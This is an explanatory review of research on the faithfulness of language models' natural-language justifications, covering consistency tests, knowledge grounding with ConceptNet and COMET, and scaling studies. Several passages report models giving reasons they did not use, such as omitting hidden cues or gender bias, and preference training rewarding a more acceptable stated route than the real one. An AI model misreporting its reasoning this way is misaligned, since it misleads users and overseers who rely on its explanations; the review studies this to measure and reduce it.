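All these tests can expose unfaithful justifications, but none can prove that a justification is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that one counterexample can show that an explanation method isn't always faithful, while proving that it is would require checking an enormous number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is always a simplification. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks, than whether it is faithful.

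Parcalabescu and Frank go further and argue that the existing tests don't measure faithfulness at all. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they measure self-consistency. A model could pass even if separate internal processes produced its answers and its reasons. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models, the results differed widely from test to test, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

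*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that many current models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so even a failed test is not always conclusive. An answer that changes after an insertion may have changed by chance, and a careful tester has to repeat both versions of the question several times.

### The argument for a link

The argument that missing common sense leads to unfaithful justifications has three premises and a conclusion:

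1. **Missing fact.** The model lacks a fact that the question requires, such as that a dirt bike is a motorbike.
2. **Substitute.** Its answer therefore rests on something else, such as a word that often goes with one of the labels.
3. **Reward.** Its training rewards reasons that sound human, and a person would cite a fact about dirt bikes, not a word pattern.
4. **Conclusion.** The model therefore gives a reason that it did not use.

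The premise that the model lacks the relevant fact probably held for many of GPT-2's errors. It holds less often for later models, which often failed to apply facts they had, as with Alice's brother and the slotted spoon. But the argument doesn't require the fact to be missing, because a model that has the fact and fails to apply it must also base its answer on something else.

A recent version of the claim concerns facts that rarely appear in training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that justifications are especially misleading when a model has no robust representation of the fact in question, because people can more easily catch errors about well-known subjects by comparing several sources. This would make unfaithful justifications about rare facts harder to detect, but it doesn't show that they are more common.

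The best evidence for the substitute premise comes from an experiment that Camburu and colleagues ran when they introduced e-SNLI. Using only the second sentence of each question, they trained one model to predict the label and another to write the reason. On the first 100 test questions, the label model was right 66 times, but the other model wrote only about seven correct reasons. Word patterns can therefore produce many correct labels but very few correct reasons.

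Another of their models saw both sentences, chose a label and then wrote a reason for it. It got about 84% of the labels right, but in a sample of 80 correctly labelled pairs, only about 35% of its reasons were correct. The model probably reached many of its correct labels without correct reasoning, although some of the bad reasons may only show that it was poor at writing.

Neither result shows that lacking a fact causes models to rely on word patterns. A pattern that gives the right answer two thirds of the time helps a model answer whether or not it has stored the relevant facts about dirt bikes. A model that lacks the true fact may also use a false one it has stored, rather than a word pattern.

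The reward premise has the strongest support. Models trained on CoS-E or e-SNLI learn to imitate reasons that people wrote for the correct answers. Those people knew nothing about the model, so it can't learn to describe its own processing from their reasons. Agarwal and colleagues argue that later training has the same bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, and raters can see whether a reason is coherent but not whether it is faithful.

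Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found that training a model on preferences can make its explanations less faithful. During training, a program called a reward model scores both the answer and the explanation, but it has no information about how the model reached the answer. A model can therefore get a high score by reaching an answer one way and describing a more acceptable way. When Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information about which parts of the input had caused the answer, the trained model produced fewer misleading explanations. These controlled experiments did not concern common sense, but the reduction shows that the reward can cause the problem.

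### Why ignorance is not enough

Someone who thinks whales are fish will get a quiz question about mammals wrong, but can still explain the answer faithfully by saying, "I left out whales because they are fish." The reason is false, but it is the person's real reason. Similarly, a model that has stored the falsehood that a dirt bike is not a motorbike can answer "contradiction" because of it and report that reason. Ignorance alone can explain why a stated reason is false, but not why it differs from the real one. In this argument, only the reward premise explains that difference.

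The reward can also lead to unfaithful justifications when the model isn't missing any knowledge. The imagined epilepsy model gives a convincing justification because it has learned which medical facts doctors consider relevant, but it actually uses the day of the week, which the justification leaves out.

Missing common sense could still contribute, by making models rely on substitutes more often. Let k be the share of questions for which a model lacks the necessary fact. Let u₁ be the share of unfaithful justifications on those questions, and u₀ the share on all the others. The overall share is then:

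U = k × u₁ + (1 − k) × u₀

Suppose a model lacks a needed fact for 20% of questions (k), and its justifications are unfaithful 60% of the time on those questions (u₁) and 30% of the time on the rest (u₀). Overall, 36% of its justifications are unfaithful (U). If supplying the missing facts lowered u₁ to u₀ and changed nothing else, U would fall by k × (u₁ − u₀), or 6 percentage points, to 30%. In this hypothetical case, missing knowledge would account for a sixth of the unfaithful justifications, even though it doubles the risk on the questions it affects.

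Researchers could measure the real difference between u₁ and u₀ by removing a single fact from a model and checking whether its justifications become less faithful on questions that require that fact. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses models with edited knowledge to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then checks whether the usual tests can tell them apart. Using such edits to compare u₁ with u₀ would test the argument much more directly than collecting nonsensical justifications.

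Nonsensical justifications are a biased sample of unfaithful ones because they are easier to notice. A model with accurate information about dirt bikes could pick an answer from word patterns and then justify it with "A dirt bike is a motorbike". Readers would be unlikely to object because the statement is true, even though it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Giving a model more knowledge could therefore make its justifications true without making them faithful.

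### Contradictory reasons on demand

*Make Up Your Mind!* is the study that most directly connects nonsensical reasons with unfaithful ones. Camburu and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model trained on e-SNLI would contradict itself. Simply reading its output was no help. They found no contradictions in the first 50 test questions, in 20 questions about women or in 16 about snowboarding. So they developed a method that works backwards from a contradictory reason to a question that might produce it:

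1. Train a second model to do the reverse of explaining. It receives the first sentence of a pair and a reason, and generates a second sentence that would fit them.
2. Take a reason that the original model has given, such as "Dog is a type of animal", and write statements that contradict it. The program does this by deleting "not" or by moving the key words into a template for another label, as in "dog is not animal".
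3. Give each contradictory statement to the reverse model, along with the original first sentence, to get a new second sentence.
4. Show the original model the new pair, and check whether its reason exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

The method found 1,044 contradictory pairs of reasons from the 9,824 test questions, and 540 of the pairs were distinct. Some of the new sentences were garbled, such as one about a kid "riding a helmet with a helmet on training". Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged 82% of the new sentences realistic. This implies about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the number of test questions. With a sample of 100, the true number could plausibly be from about 400 to 480.

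In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The model explained that snowboarding is done outside when the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", but that it is not done outside when the second sentence was "The guy is outside". Elsewhere, it gave "A woman is a female" as one reason and "The woman is not necessarily female" as another.

The 4.51% figure is the success rate of a deliberate search for contradictions, so it doesn't estimate how often the model contradicted itself in normal use. The search also accepted only exact matches, so it missed contradictions that were worded differently.

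The model was also an LSTM, an older type of neural network, rather than a pretrained text generator. It had learned its task from e-SNLI, without GPT-2's training on millions of web pages, so its contradictions can't show what a model like GPT-2 failed to learn from such text. Jang and colleagues later found the same problem in models built on pretrained ones. On e-SNLI, their improved search found contradictions for 12.9% of the test questions with WT5, compared with 2.2% for the original method. On CoS-E, WT5 contradicted itself more often than CAGE, although people rated its justifications higher, so more plausible justifications were not necessarily more consistent.

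### Faulty reasoning or faulty reporting

According to Camburu and colleagues, a contradiction means either that at least one of the reasons is unfaithful or that the model reasoned badly in at least one of the cases. They did not investigate which was true of the pairs they found, and they note that it could vary from pair to pair.

Their model wrote the reason first, and a separate network then chose the label from that reason alone. When the model wrote that snowboarding is not done outside and answered "contradiction", the label did depend on that statement, which suggests that the reasoning was bad but accurately reported. But Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model of this kind has to settle on a label implicitly before it can write a reason for it. The statement about snowboarding may therefore not have been the real reason. The model may have leaned towards "contradiction" because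 of some word pattern and then written a sentence of the form "X is not Y", which the second network recognised as typical of that label.

Jang and colleagues observe that the contradictory reasons usually go against common sense, and they connect this with the factual errors of pretrained models. This is weaker evidence for missing common sense than it seems, because if a model generates both the statement that a dirt bike is a motorbike and the statement that it isn't, one must be false, and a false statement about ordinary objects will usually go against common sense. WT5 could also produce the true statement, so it did not lack the fact altogether. It seems more likely that WT5 applied the fact unreliably or generated a reason to fit a label.

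Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, describe the same two possibilities for justifications that lack common sense. Such a justification may be unfaithful, or the model may not have used the necessary knowledge when it made its decision. In the first case, unfaithfulness would explain the missing common sense, which is the reverse of what the argument for a link claims.

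The blue suit example fits their version better. The model correctly changed its answer to "contradiction" when the word "blue" appeared, and the change probably had nothing to do with height. The nonsense appeared only in the reason it gave, "A man is not a tall person", which taken at face value suggests that the model lacked the knowledge that men can be tall.

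## What happens when a model is given commonsense knowledge

If missing facts lead models to give reasons they didn't use, then supplying the facts should make their reasons more faithful. Researchers have tried this through knowledge grounding, which gives a model relevant facts from an outside source before it answers or justifies an answer. Most of them measured whether people found the justifications convincing or whether the justifications were consistent with each other, but justifications can become more convincing and consistent without becoming more faithful.

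### Looking facts up and generating them

One source of facts is ConceptNet. A program searches it for the words in a question and retrieves entries that contain them, such as "take a nap, Causes, have energy". This fails if ConceptNet has no entry for a phrase, and its coverage of everyday life is thin. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) report in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* that 90% of its 3.4 million English entries concern categories and word relations, such as synonyms or the fact that a mango is a fruit.

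Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a model, COMET, to generate commonsense facts. They gave GPT the first two parts of entries from the knowledge graphs ConceptNet or ATOMIC, such as "take a nap" and "Causes", and trained it to write the third. COMET can then complete entries about things that neither graph mentions. When the model gave only its first choice, crowd workers accepted 91.7% of its ConceptNet-style facts and 77.5% of its ATOMIC-style facts, compared with 86.2% of the real ATOMIC entries. When it generated ten candidates for each ATOMIC prompt, they accepted only about 56%.

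COMET's knowledge comes partly from GPT's pretraining. The only training entry about mangoes was that people use them for salsa, but COMET correctly generated that a mango is a fruit. A copy without the pretraining generated that it is a spice.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect with the largest GPT-2. Crowd workers accepted 36.6% of its facts before COMET training and 72.5% afterwards, even though the training entries did not include the subjects it was tested on. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training may give a model a way to express knowledge it already has. So if COMET's facts help another language model, that model may have lacked them or may have stored them without applying them.

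### RExC and the bicycle race

Majumder and colleagues used COMET in RExC, a system that answers questions and justifies its answers. One of their examples is an e-SNLI question about men in a bicycle race and people riding bikes. RExC handles it in five steps:

1. It selects the parts of the question that matter most for the answer, here "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. COMET generates a large pool of facts about them.
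3. RExC selects the most relevant facts, including that a bicycle race requires bikes and that men are people.
4. It writes a justification based on the question and these facts.
5. It predicts the answer, "entailment", from the justification and the question.

RExC trains all its steps together except COMET, which stays fixed. The training data include correct answers and human-written justifications, but don't mark which words or facts to select.

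Commonsense facts can clearly change the justification a model writes. In one ComVE question, the nonsensical statement is "Coffee depresses people". The best earlier system justified this choice with "Coffee does not depress people", which only negates the statement. COMET generated the facts that coffee contains caffeine and is a stimulant, and RExC wrote "Coffee contains caffeine and is a popular stimulant."

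To compare versions of the system, Majumder and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each justification supported the answer. "Yes" counted as 100, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0. These are the average ratings for 250 justifications per version and dataset:

| Version | ComVE | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RExC | 87.3 | 94.9 | 87.4 |
| All facts kept, with no selection among them | 84.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 |
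| Knowledge, but no input selection | 67.2 | 83.4 | 66.7 |
| Neither knowledge nor input selection | 66.6 | 82.9 | 65.9 |
| ConceptNet lookup instead of COMET | 62.2 | 87.6 | 79.3 |
| Human-written justifications | 91.6 | 98.1 | 84.8 |

The full system beat the version without knowledge or input selection by about 21 points on both ComVE and CoS-E. Majumder and colleagues credit background knowledge for the better justifications, but the full system also uses input selection, and knowledge without it added less than one point on any dataset. They did not test input selection alone, so it may have helped even without COMET. It seems more likely that the two work together, since the selected words determine which facts COMET generates, and facts about irrelevant words are of little use.

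A poor source of knowledge can be worse than none. On ComVE, the version that looked up knowledge in ConceptNet scored 4.4 points below the version without knowledge. On e-SNLI, the lookup version did better than the one without knowledge, even though ConceptNet returned nothing for 23% of the questions. It gained most on CoS-E, perhaps because its question writers had started from ConceptNet entries.

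### Better reasons for the same answers

Adding COMET's facts improved RExC's answers much less than its justifications. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.2% on ComVE, from 92.2% to 92.9% on e-SNLI and from 80.8% to 83.6% on CoS-E. The system could already answer nearly all the ComVE questions without the facts, but its justifications for those answers were often poor, and the facts made them more convincing.

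We would expect something different if missing knowledge is linked to unfaithfulness. If the system had been answering from word patterns because it lacked facts, supplying the facts should have changed how it answered. It may have done so, since a system can reach the same answer in a better way. But the ratings would also have risen if the system had kept using word patterns and only written better reasons. The workers also rated only justifications for correct answers, which leaves out many of the questions where a missing fact would have mattered most.

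Other researchers found less benefit from outside knowledge. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of knowledge and had crowd workers rate the results in detail. Even large differences in automatic scores were not reflected in how the workers rated the explanations or the common sense in them. The knowledge stored in language models sometimes made reasoning about numbers and negations worse.

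### Whether RExC became more faithful

Majumder and colleagues tested RExC for faithfulness with Wiegreffe and colleagues' two tests, one on noise and one on important input words, and it passed both. But T5 had already passed both without added knowledge, so RExC's result doesn't show that the knowledge improved its faithfulness.

In the main text, Majumder and colleagues compare the effect of removing important words with that of removing random ones. Their appendix extends the tests to all five of their datasets, two of which include images. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes a comparison between the full system and the version without knowledge, which would have been useful.

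They also measured how much RExC's answers depended on the facts it selected. They report that removing those facts and retraining the system lowered accuracy on ComVE by 56 points, while removing random facts lowered it by 12. This suggests that RExC relied heavily on the selected facts, but the 56-point drop is hard to reconcile with the 96.0% scored by the version that never had any facts. The drop would leave RExC's accuracy at about 41%, which is worse than guessing between two statements.

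A model may not use the facts it receives. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, significantly changed the meaning and structure of knowledge graphs, but the models given these graphs performed as well as before. These results raise doubts about explanations that cite a fact in the graph as the basis for an answer.

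A fact can also help by sharing words with the right answer. In an example from *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020), the question is what you should do when you travel in case of unexpected costs, and the answer is "have money". COMET supplied the statement "As a result, they want to make sure they have enough money." A model could choose the right option by matching "have" and "money", without inferring why travellers need savings.

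### Searching for contradictions with ConceptNet

Jang and colleagues used ConceptNet both to find contradictory justifications and to reduce their number. They adapted Camburu and colleagues' search, creating the contradictory statements with three rules:

- Add or remove "not".
- Replace an adjective or adverb with an antonym from ConceptNet.
- Replace a noun at the end of the sentence with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human".

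For CoS-E, the search changes only the wrong options. WT5 first explained that a person who is good at sports is considered talented. After the search made "untalented" one of the options, WT5 chose it and explained that such a person is considered untalented.

The new search took 40 minutes on e-SNLI, while the original took ten days. It also exposed odd entries in ConceptNet, such as "man" listed as an antonym of "person". Jang and colleagues inspected 3,000 of the detected contradictions and excluded the faulty entries they found.

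### Adding facts to reduce contradictions

To make the models more consistent, Jang and colleagues added ConceptNet facts to each question:

1. Identify the things mentioned in the part of the question that stays fixed.
2. Retrieve every ConceptNet entry that contains one of them.
3. Score the entries and keep the best one for each thing.
4. Turn these entries into sentences and add them after the question.

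The score of an entry is:

s = w × N / N_r

Here w is the weight ConceptNet gives the entry, and N_r is the number of retrieved entries with the same relation. N is the same for all entries about one thing, so it doesn't affect their order. Suppose ConceptNet has eight "RelatedTo" entries and two "IsA" entries for "dirt bike". A "RelatedTo" entry with a weight of 2 scores 2/8, or 0.25, before multiplying by N. An "IsA" entry with a weight of 1 scores 1/2, or 0.5, so it ranks higher. The formula favours less common relations, which are often more specific.

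For the question about the man riding a dirt bike in the desert, the method added that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. It also added two irrelevant items, the fact that air has oxygen and an entry linking "desert" with "leave". WT5 then answered "entailment" to both versions of the question and explained both times that a dirt bike is a motorbike.

This table shows the share of test questions for which the search found a contradiction, and the average human rating of the justifications on a scale from 0 to 100. The NILE system writes a reason for each possible label before choosing one.

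| Model and dataset | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | 80 | 82 |
| WT5, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | 76 | 80 |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | 43 | 44 |
| WT5, CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | 55 | 56 |

Contradictions became rarer in every case, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The CoS-E percentages are consistent with a test of about 950 questions, which would mean that CAGE's contradictions fell from four to one and WT5's from nine to eight. Jang and colleagues mark both changes as statistically significant, but both involve very few questions.

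The paper doesn't mark WT5's drop on e-SNLI as significant. The e-SNLI figures count only contradictions from natural-sounding questions, and the researchers estimated the share of questions that sound natural by checking 50 per model. With a sample that small, each estimate could be off by about ten percentage points, which is enough to account for WT5's entire drop.

Overall, the added facts prevented 58% of the contradictions found in the original models, and about 20% of the contradictions in the new versions had not been found in the originals. These two figures can't both hold for WT5 on e-SNLI, because if the facts had prevented 58% of its contradictions, over half of those in the new version would have to be new to keep the total at 11.45%.

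One failure involved a family enjoying the ocean waves at their feet. The method added the "fact" that feet have fingerprints, and WT5 generated the explanation that waves lapping at their feet implies that they are not at the beach. We would expect this kind of failure from a program that selects facts without regard to what is needed to answer the question.

Some of the successes are harder to explain. NILE originally gave both "A dog is not a bird" and "A dog is a bird" as reasons. It stopped contradicting itself when the method added that a dog is distinct from a cat and that snow is related to water. Jang and colleagues think NILE inferred that dogs also differ from other animals. Alternatively, any extra text might have changed NILE's wording enough for the search to fail. Adding random facts to the same questions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

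With the added facts, human ratings rose by only one to four points. WT5 still had higher ratings but lower consistency than CAGE on CoS-E. Jang and colleagues did not measure whether the added facts made the justifications more faithful.

### Keeping the knowledge the same

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) designed PINTO to make a model depend more on the reasons it receives. A language model with 20 billion parameters writes a reason for each answer option without being told which one is correct. A much smaller T5 model then reads the question and the reasons and chooses an option.

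T5 could ignore the reasons and answer from patterns in the question. To discourage this, the team also trained it on damaged reasons. They hid the reason completely or replaced 30% of its words with random ones, and trained T5 to be less confident in these cases. The target probability for each option was:

new target = (1 − ε) × old target + ε / number of options

When the reasons are intact, the target is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. When they are damaged, the target is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the others, assuming five options and an illustrative ε of 0.5. If T5 ignored the reasons, it would be equally confident in both cases and could not meet both targets.

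The team measured faithfulness with the adjusted simulatability score from Hase and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, the score was 18.75 with ordinary training and 24.22 with PINTO's training. Both versions received the same reasons, so added knowledge can't explain the difference. The gains on three other datasets were between one and two points. A simpler method that sometimes hides the question during training did slightly better than PINTO on one of these datasets, OpenBookQA.

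Even after this training, T5 depended only weakly on the reasons. Reasons written for a different question lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for the version with ordinary training. The drop should have been far larger if T5 had based most of its answers on the reasons. Its normal accuracy was 61.7%, only three points above that of a T5 model that received no reasons.

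Models can also improve their justifications without retraining. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, four open models with seven or eight billion parameters answer a question, justify the answer and then revise the justification up to three times. Before each revision, the model receives as feedback either its own written critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most for its answer. The method finds these words by examining the model's internal activity or by asking the model.

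The measure is the counterfactual test from Atanasova and colleagues, in which a justification fails if it omits an inserted word that changed the answer. These are the average failure rates for the four models:

| Justifications | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| After revision with important words | 50.5% | 29.9% | 27.7% | 36.0% |

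ECQA pairs CommonsenseQA questions with a different set of human-written explanations. The models received no outside facts for any of the three datasets. Written critiques helped less than lists of words, lowering the average failure rate only to 47.6%.

The improvement is partly due to how closely the method matches the test. If adding "blue" before "suit" changes a model's answer, "blue" will probably be on its list of important words. The revised justification is then likely to mention "blue", which is enough to pass. The revised justifications were also longer, which made them more likely to include the right word. A mention of "blue" is still useful if that word changed the answer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the justification is faithful.

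### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the model

These results suggest a basic problem with using outside facts to make justifications faithful. COMET can give a model the fact that dirt bikes are motorcycles, but not information about whether that fact led to the model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that models lack information about their own prediction process when they write explanations. If so, adding facts about the world won't provide that information.

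Some evidence suggests that models have useful information about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares models' own explanations with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers to related questions, even when the other model was stronger. A stronger model usually knows at least as much about the world, so greater world knowledge did not make up for the lack of inside information.

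In another approach, described in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025), a model first writes out its reasoning and then uses it to produce both the answer and the justification. The model often copied intermediate decisions from this reasoning, so its answers and justifications usually agreed. This approach doesn't add any outside facts.

### Testing the causal claim directly

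The evidence suggests that knowledge grounding improves plausibility when the facts fit the question. RExC's plausibility ratings rose substantially, although input selection may account for some of the gain. The evidence that grounding improves consistency is weaker because the improvements were small and Jang and colleagues did not compare relevant facts with random ones.

None of these experiments shows that supplying facts makes justifications more faithful. PINTO's training and the revised justifications improved scores on faithfulness tests without new facts, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the poor scores, though it could still contribute. To test this, researchers could check which facts a model already has, then run the counterfactual test on that model with relevant facts, with irrelevant facts of the same length, and with no added facts.

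If missing knowledge causes unfaithful justifications, supplying relevant facts should lower the failure rate most on questions where the model lacked them. If irrelevant facts worked just as well, the extra text would better explain the improvement than the knowledge it contained. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) offers a method for estimating from a model's internals, word by word, how it combines stored knowledge with supplied text as it writes a justification. This could show whether the justification drew on a supplied fact, but researchers would still have to test whether the answer did.

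## Whether more capable models give more faithful justifications

Researchers can test whether missing common sense causes unfaithful justifications by supplying facts or by comparing models that differ in common sense. GPT-2 lacked many everyday facts, while the strongest models now match people on some text-based tests. If a lack of common sense caused the unfaithfulness, justifications should have become more faithful as models improved.

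The improvement should also level off. In the earlier invented example, a model that lacked a necessary fact for 20% of questions gave unfaithful justifications 36% of the time. If a larger model lacks a fact for only 5% of questions and nothing else changes, that rate falls to 31.5%. Extra knowledge alone cannot bring it below 30%, the rate on questions where no fact is missing, so a much larger fall would mean that something besides common sense had also improved.

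### Hidden cues and the first tests of size

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts with cues that favoured a particular answer. In one setup, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option (a). According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), cues that favoured a wrong answer could lower accuracy significantly, and the models often wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answer. The test counts this reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the cue, and that we shouldn't expect a model to mention a cue it hasn't recognised.

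*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its justifications cited skills, personality and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its justifications still never mentioned gender. A lack of everyday knowledge does not seem to explain the omission.

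*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first well-known study of model size, found the opposite of the predicted trend. It tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, including HellaSwag, and measured how often a model's answer changed when it wrote out its reasoning first. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before reasoning. On six of the eight tasks, the answer changed most often for the 13-billion-parameter model, and on most tasks it changed less and less often as models grew beyond that size.

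But a model that can answer without writing anything may still describe its reasons accurately, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. The measure can also score a larger model as less faithful because it has more common sense. A small model may have to write that an elephant is bigger than a fridge before it can identify the nonsensical sentence, while a larger model can identify it immediately.

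Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in some open models, but also a flaw in the measure. Small models often favoured one answer letter whatever the question, and this preference kept their answers the same regardless of their reasoning. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each model's score by how often it picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected scores closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction), so the researchers doubted that the measure captures faithfulness.

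Some of that correlation comes from the correction. With four options, a model that always finds the right answer will pick the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its unfaithfulness score by four, while a model that always picks "A" keeps its original score. The study is a good reason to distrust the early trend, but it doesn't show that accurate models are less faithful.

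### Mentioning the words that mattered

The best evidence for the prediction comes from tasks that depend on everyday knowledge. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models from 13 families on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. Like Atanasova and colleagues, they inserted a word into each question and checked whether the justification mentioned it.

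A model can pass the original version of this test every time by repeating the whole question as its justification, which mentions every inserted word but doesn't show which ones affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and whether the justification mentions it.

The effect is how much probability moves from one answer to another. In one example, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. It assigned "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned "entailment" 93.8%, an effect of 0.94. The new justification was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not include the word "greyish".

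A simpler version of the measure records only whether the answer changed. Here is an invented result for 1,000 insertions:

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Justification mentions the word | 60 | 90 |
| Justification leaves it out | 40 | 810 |

The model mentions 60% of the words that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, which gives a correlation of 0.42. If it mentioned every word, there would be no correlation.

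However, the correlation also depends on how often answers change. If only 14 of the 1,000 insertions had changed the answer, the same rates of 60% and 10% would give a correlation of 0.19. Changes were this rare for Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model from Alibaba, whose answer changed after only 1.4% of insertions on ComVE.

Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC to avoid this problem. They ask each model for justifications of different lengths and combine the two rates for each length into one score. A score of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information, and a score of 1 means the model can mention exactly the words that mattered. The 60% and 10% rates from the table alone would give a score of 0.75, however rarely the answer changed.

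Larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each family, and every measure rose with accuracy on the tasks. This fits the prediction well, but accuracy here reflects more than common sense. Some of the smallest models scored below chance because they couldn't put their answers in the required format, and such models will probably also struggle to write useful justifications.

Siegel and colleagues also caution that on ordinary commonsense tasks, plausible and faithful reasons probably don't conflict for an accurate model. If a model answers "entailment" because a dirt bike is a motorbike, its real reason is also the one people would approve of. This suggests that better common sense could make justifications more faithful even if a model never learned to report on itself. The benefit wouldn't extend to the nurse example, where people would object to the real reason.

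### Editing a text to change the answer

The steepest trend comes from Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families in three stages:

1. The model classifies a text, for example judging a film review as negative.
2. It makes the smallest edit that it expects to reverse its own answer, such as changing "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable".
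3. It classifies the edited text without being told what its first answer was.

An edit counts as faithful if the answer changes. These are the success rates, averaged over three ways of prompting:

| Task and family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 4.2% (1 billion parameters) | 89.3% (70 billion) |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% (1.5 billion) | 87.3% (72 billion) |
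| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 19.8% (1 billion) | 88.5% (70 billion) |
| e-SNLI, Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% (1.5 billion) | 93.6% (72 billion) |

Each doubling in model size added an average of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7), but performance plateaued on film reviews. There, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters already succeeded 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than the one with 70 billion. At the average rate, the larger model would have gained about 37 points.

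A successful edit shows that the model can predict its own answer, but the model may not need any information about its own processing to do this. Almost any competent classifier would change its answer if "dull" became "engaging", so understanding film reviews can be enough to pass. A very small model may fail only because it can't follow the instruction to edit.

One of the prompting methods had the model list the words behind its answer before editing them. This usually made the edits overlap more with the evidence that people had highlighted, but it didn't consistently make them more faithful. The study adapted its test from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful type for Llama 2, while lists of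 important words were the most faithful for Mistral, another open model.

### Where the trend stops

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested more capable models than these, although newer ones have since replaced them. It gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 7,000 pairs of related questions. Five observer models, some of which were also among the 18, predicted how each model would answer the second question in a pair. They were first shown only the model's answer to the first question, and then its justification as well.

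The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the justifications deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with justification − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers predict 80% of a model's answers correctly without its justifications and 86% with them. The gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. For a second model, the justifications raise the observers' accuracy from 60% to 68%. This gain is larger, but it is 8 points out of a possible 40, so the NSG is only 20%. A negative NSG means the justifications made the predictions worse.

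All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. The score rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among Google's open Gemma 3 models, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones. The study also counted highly misleading justifications, those that led all five observers to the wrong prediction:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger or more capable model |
|---|---|---|
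| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

The rate of unfaithfulness fell from about 15% in the smallest model to about 7% in the frontier models, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash. We would expect a fall followed by a plateau if missing knowledge caused some of the unfaithfulness and other factors caused the rest.

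But the tasks have little to do with common sense. Six of the seven datasets are tables of facts about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. A model might have to predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave the company. A small model may do badly because it lacks medical knowledge or applies its criteria inconsistently, neither of which is a commonsense deficit.

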